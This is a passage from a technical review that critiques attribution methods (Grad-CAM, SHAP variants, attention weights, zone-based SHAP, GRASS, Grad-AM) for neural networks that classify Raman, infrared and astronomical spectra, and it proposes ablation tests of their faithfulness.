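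Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that their maps do not show whether the network would respond correctly if an oxygen band appeared. Simulated spectra make this easy to test directly, by adding oxygen while keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the output rises. The test would also separate the effect of oxygen from that of the extra methane and carbon dioxide in the Archean atmospheres, which the network could use as indirect signs that oxygen is absent.

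The usual remedy is to average over several references, as gradient SHAP does. This makes a complete blind spot less likely but mixes several comparisons into one map. A set of contaminated spectra is a better reference than a mixture of the whole dataset for explaining why the network called a sample pure rather than contaminated.

### Coarse and blurred maps

Halving the length of a 1,000-channel spectrum three times leaves 125 positions, eight channels apart. When software stretches a Grad-CAM map back to full length, a single active position becomes a triangle 16 channels wide at its base. If the filters are nine channels wide, each position also draws on 64 channels of the original spectrum, so the map cannot show which of those channels mattered.

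Peaks can also move if the network does not pad the ends of the spectrum. Each convolution then trims the activation maps, leaving only 118 positions in this example. The first position is centred 32 channels from the edge, but ordinary stretching places it about four channels away. The displacement is zero in the middle of the spectrum and grows to 28 channels at either end. In a Raman spectrum with one channel per wavenumber, that is enough to assign a peak to the wrong bond. Blake and colleagues obtained off-centre Grad-CAM maps from planted peaks, so the resolution problem does occur in practice.

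Moving a planted peak along the spectrum tests for both displacement and poor resolution, since the map's maximum should stay exactly on the peak. Software can correct the displacement by placing each map position at the centre of the spectral channels used to compute it. Taking the map from an earlier layer improves the resolution, but that layer's output reflects less of the network's processing.

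Grad-CAM also gives each activation map a single weight, which causes an error that finer resolution would not fix. Suppose a map has two positions, both with an activation of 1, and the derivatives of the class output there are +3 and −1. Their average is +1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions the same positive score, although activation at the second lowers the class output. The error disappears if the network averages each activation map before its later layers, because all the derivatives within a map are then equal. It is a risk in networks whose dense layers have separate weights for each position.

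Chin and colleagues found this pattern in their cholera-toxin network. Grad-CAM strongly highlighted 1500–1650 cm⁻¹ for spectra with toxin, but two other gradient methods did not. In several activation maps, the derivatives were mainly positive below 1450 cm⁻¹ and negative between 1500 and 1650 cm⁻¹. Their sum was positive, so Grad-CAM gave the whole map a positive weight, including between 1500 and 1650 cm⁻¹.

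Wide filters blur maps of the input too. If the output depends on one position after a convolution with a filter $k$ channels wide, the gradient spreads over all $k$ channels. Candebat, Sacco and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stellar parameters and their uncertainties from high-resolution spectroscopy*, trained a network on stellar spectra of 17,000 points and found that the gradient maps never fell to zero, which they attribute to large filters.

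These gradients are correct, since a change at any of those points does alter the output, but a highlighted point isn't necessarily evidence of an absorption line there. Wide filters also don't always ruin a map. Some filters in Barbosa and colleagues' networks spanned 75 of 151 channels and others 105 of 141, but the largest oxygen attribution for modern planets was at 762 nm in both cases.

Changing the filters may change the model as well as the map. When Chin and colleagues used only one filter width per network, the small peaks gradually disappeared from the map as the filters got wider, and the widest filters produced narrow peaks that matched nothing in the toxin. They suspect these narrow peaks are artefacts of representing fine detail with a wide filter. But the network may have used those parts of the spectrum, and only ablation could show whether it did.

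### Two kinds of Shapley value

SHAP needs a value for the model's output when only some channels are known. There are two ways to define it. The interventional value keeps the known channels and draws the others from the dataset without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

The conditional value draws only from spectra that agree with the known channels:

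$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Take two channels that always carry the same signal $u$, measured from its average, and a model that reads only the first, $f = x_1$:

| Known channels | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1 | $u$ | $u$ |
| Channel 2 | 0 | $u$ |
| Both | $u$ | $u$ |

Averaging over the two orders in which the channels can be added gives interventional scores of $u$ and 0. The conditional scores are $u/2$ each, because the value of channel 2 determines that of channel 1.

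The interventional scores reflect the model, which ignores channel 2, while the conditional scores reflect the data, in which either channel is enough to predict the output. Two of the earlier tests match these scores. Overwriting channel 2 in the fixed model does not change its output, which agrees with the interventional score. Removing channel 1 and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use channel 2, which agrees with the conditional scores. An engineer choosing wavelengths for a cheaper instrument may prefer the conditional scores, but they do not show what an existing network uses.

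Interventional scores have a different weakness because they depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic spectra. The model $f = 10x_1 - 9x_2$ also outputs $u$ for every real spectrum, but its interventional scores are $10u$ and $-9u$. These scores correctly describe the formula, including how it responds when the two channels differ, which never happens in a real spectrum. In a nonlinear network, training may not have constrained the outputs for such spectra. Passos gives a related warning that SHAP and LIME assume independent features.

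SHAP for spectra is usually interventional. Contreras and colleagues explain that software replaces an absent channel with zero, a mean or a value from the training set, regardless of the neighbouring channels. This may be one reason they found SHAP values of opposite sign at neighbouring wavenumbers of a sesame-oil spectrum.

Conditional scores make broad bands look unimportant. If a band of 40 identical channels has a total effect of 1, each channel scores 0.025. An isolated channel with an effect of 0.1 then scores four times as high as each channel in the band, although the band's total effect is ten times as large. *Explainable AI-Based Feature Selection Approaches for Raman Spectroscopy* similarly warns that highly correlated wavenumbers marked as important may only partly represent a class.

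Putting both channels into one zone resolves the example, since the zone gets $u$ under either definition. The disagreement returns if the correlated channels are in different zones, as with the several peaks of DNA. SHAPCA addresses that case by grouping channels that vary together, wherever they lie. *Phenotype Classification of Intact Cells by NMR Spectroscopy through Machine Learning Approaches* instead uses Owen values, which apply the Shapley rule to nested groups of features. Its model was a random forest, so the result is not direct evidence about neural networks.

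### Averages over a class

Averaging attribution maps over a class can suggest a strategy that the network doesn't use on any single spectrum. If a network recognises half the samples of a class by peak A and the other half by peak B, the mean map highlights both peaks, just as it would if the network combined them in every sample. Computing a map for the average spectrum of the class can be worse, because the network may not detect either peak in it. If each peak has a height of 1 where it occurs, both have a height of 0.5 in the average spectrum, and a network that responds only to peaks above 0.6 will miss them.

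Signed scores add a second problem, because positive and negative values cancel. A region whose score is +1 in 68% of spectra and −1 in the rest has a mean of 0.36, although its size is 1 every time. Barbosa and colleagues measured this cancellation by dividing the size of the mean score by the mean size of the scores. A ratio of 1 means that nothing cancels. For ozone on planets like the modern Earth, with one figure for each telescope, they found:

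| Region | Ratio | Share of total absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet, below 350 nm | 0.99 and 0.82 | 12.1% and 17.8% |
| Visible, 400–700 nm | 0.36 and 0.38 | 34.3% and 37.8% |

The mean signed map makes the ultraviolet band look like the main source of the ozone estimate. Averaging absolute scores instead gives the visible region two to three times as much weight. Ozone absorbs in the visible, so the extra weight could reflect a real signal that the signed average hides.

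But averages of absolute attributions are biased too. Random noise around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ has an average size of about $0.8\sigma$, so 50 useless channels would add up to $40\sigma$. One of the spectra has 94 visible channels but only eight ultraviolet ones, so noise can add far more to the visible total. Overwriting each region in individual spectra and measuring the change in the ozone estimate would show which average is more misleading.

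Candebat and colleagues averaged signed gradients over all their test stars and only then took absolute values. The resulting map suggests that the network estimates titanium mostly from the lines of other elements. This may be correct. They also report that the network's titanium estimates vary less within star clusters than those of the original survey, which would happen if the network could not detect unusual titanium abundances, but also if its estimates were simply less noisy.

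They also split the stars into five groups by aluminium content, and in the groups with more aluminium the network clearly relied on a pair of aluminium lines near 8773 Å. Splitting the data this way is useful, but it reveals only differences related to the chosen variable. Grouping the maps by similarity avoids having to choose a variable, though noisy maps can form meaningless groups. With either method, a deletion test can check whether each spectrum's own map does better than the class average.

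### Attention weights

Transformers and some convolutional networks contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions along the spectrum. For each position the layer computes

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where the weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and $v_j$ holds the information from position $j$. Many authors plot the weights as an attribution map, since they come free with the prediction.

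A position with a large weight can still contribute little. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 contributes 0.009, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1 contributes 0.1, about eleven times as much. Later layers may then zero out either contribution or reverse its sign.

The positions that an attention layer weights may not correspond to wavelengths either. Barbosa and colleagues placed the attention layer after the wide convolutions in their networks, so each position already mixes information from much of the spectrum. A plot of the attention weights against wavelength would look far more precise than it was. They used integrated gradients for their maps instead.

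Passos argues that attention weights are not necessarily causal explanations, and asks researchers to mask the regions with high attention and measure how much performance drops. The celery study ran this test on its learned weights for spectral regions, and the evidence was strongest for the chlorophyll band. That result covers only one network, so attention weights in other networks need the same tests as any other map, including retraining with new seeds.

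### Zone-based SHAP and LIME

Contreras and colleagues developed their zone-based method because maps of single channels were noisy. They trained RamanNet, a network with 446,182 weights, to recognise eight cooking oils from 320 Raman spectra. They then used SHAP to explain why its output for a correctly classified sesame oil was 0.915, when the average output was 0.106.

The nine highest-ranked of 584 single channels explained 34.5% of this rise in one version of SHAP and 43.2% in another. The top nine of 22 zones explained about 89%. This share is higher partly because nine is a larger fraction of 22 than of 584. If every unit mattered equally, nine zones would explain 41% of the rise and nine channels only 1.5%.

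Zones have a more solid advantage in computation. There are about 4.2 million subsets of 22 zones, few enough for an exact calculation, whereas hundreds of single channels require an approximation. Zones also remove arbitrary differences between neighbouring channels. But one score per zone hides what happens inside it. The score for a zone covering the whole water band in fruit cannot show whether a network uses the height of the band or a shift of its shoulders. Near-infrared bands also often overlap so much that there are no valleys between them in which to place the zone edges.

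Contreras and colleagues judged the maps by their agreement with known peaks of oils and fats and with the single-channel methods. This agreement does not justify their conclusion that the network uses adequate information and "has no bias", because a network can use a real fat peak and still depend on differences between particular bottles. On bottles kept out of training, the network recognised only 37% of grape-seed oil spectra.

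The study reports no deletion curve, random ranking or randomisation check, so its evidence bears on whether the explanations are plausible, not on whether they show what the model uses. It advises against LIME because LIME's results vary between runs, which is a different fault from unfaithfulness. Passos also recommends grouping wavelengths, but asks for a comparison with perturbation tests. Use of the method is spreading. *ATR-FTIR Spectroscopy of Saliva and Machine Learning as a Screening Test* uses SHAP scores for spectral zones to interpret a network that detects Sjögren's disease, an autoimmune condition.

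### Segments chosen by gradients

A newer method, GRASS, uses the network's gradients to set where the regions begin and end. Yang, Meng and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing Explainability in Raman Spectroscopy Classification with SHAP and Spectral Segmentation* (2026). The trade magazine Spectroscopy's *Addressing the AI Black Box Gap in Spectral Analysis* (2026) reports that it divides a spectrum into continuous segments and then computes a SHAP score for each.

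The dataset contained 3,000 Raman spectra of three pesticides (paraquat, tricyclazole and thiram) and their three pairwise mixtures. The highlighted segments closely matched the expected molecular signatures. The method performed consistently across different normalisations and architectures, and on hyperspectral images.

Neither finding, as Spectroscopy reports them, tests faithfulness. Agreement with expected signatures shows that the maps are plausible, and consistency across settings shows a form of stability. The article mentions no ablation or randomisation check. The mixtures would allow a good ablation check, because a network must detect thiram to tell paraquat with thiram from pure paraquat. If the maps are faithful, removing the segments credited to thiram should change the prediction from the mixture to pure paraquat, while removing random segments of the same width should not.

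Segment borders based on gradients may also have the same faults as gradients. If the method differentiates a saturated probability, noise could determine where a segment ends. The borders can also change after retraining, so comparing maps from two seeds would first require converting both to a common set of zones.

### Activation maps for weak Raman peaks

Chin and colleagues designed Grad-AM to avoid Grad-CAM's single weight per activation map. It scores each position $j$ separately:

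$$s_j = \sum_k \operatorname{sign}(A^k_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_j}$$

Grad-AM uses the sign of each activation to correct for filters that turn a peak upside down. It then rescales the scores and sets negative ones to zero for the heat map. This removes the cause of the false highlight at 1500–1650 cm⁻¹. But because the formula uses only the sign, activations of 0.01 and 5 get the same score if their derivatives are equal. Grad-AM therefore measures sensitivity, and saturation can still affect its scores.

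To check the map, Chin and colleagues looked for peaks that grow with the dose of toxin. The network had learned from untreated samples and samples at the lowest dose, between which no single peak differed significantly, so the higher doses offered some independent evidence. Peaks with positive scores from the narrowest filters grew with the dose, but so did peaks with negative scores, so growth alone cannot confirm the map.

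They explain the negative scores by greater variation among the treated samples, and suggest that highlighted places without a visible peak, such as 903 cm⁻¹, mark features too faint to see. Each explanation is reasonable, but if both are allowed, almost no result could have counted against the map. Matches with amino acids are also weak evidence, because the toxin's ten most common amino acids have so many Raman peaks that a highlighted wavenumber could easily lie near one by chance.

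The region at 1500–1650 cm⁻¹ is a better test because the two methods give conflicting results there. Slightly weakening the signal in that region in treated samples should lower the network's score for toxin if Grad-CAM is right, and raise it if Grad-AM's negative scores are right. The experiment would take seconds, since there are only 21 original test spectra from treated samples.
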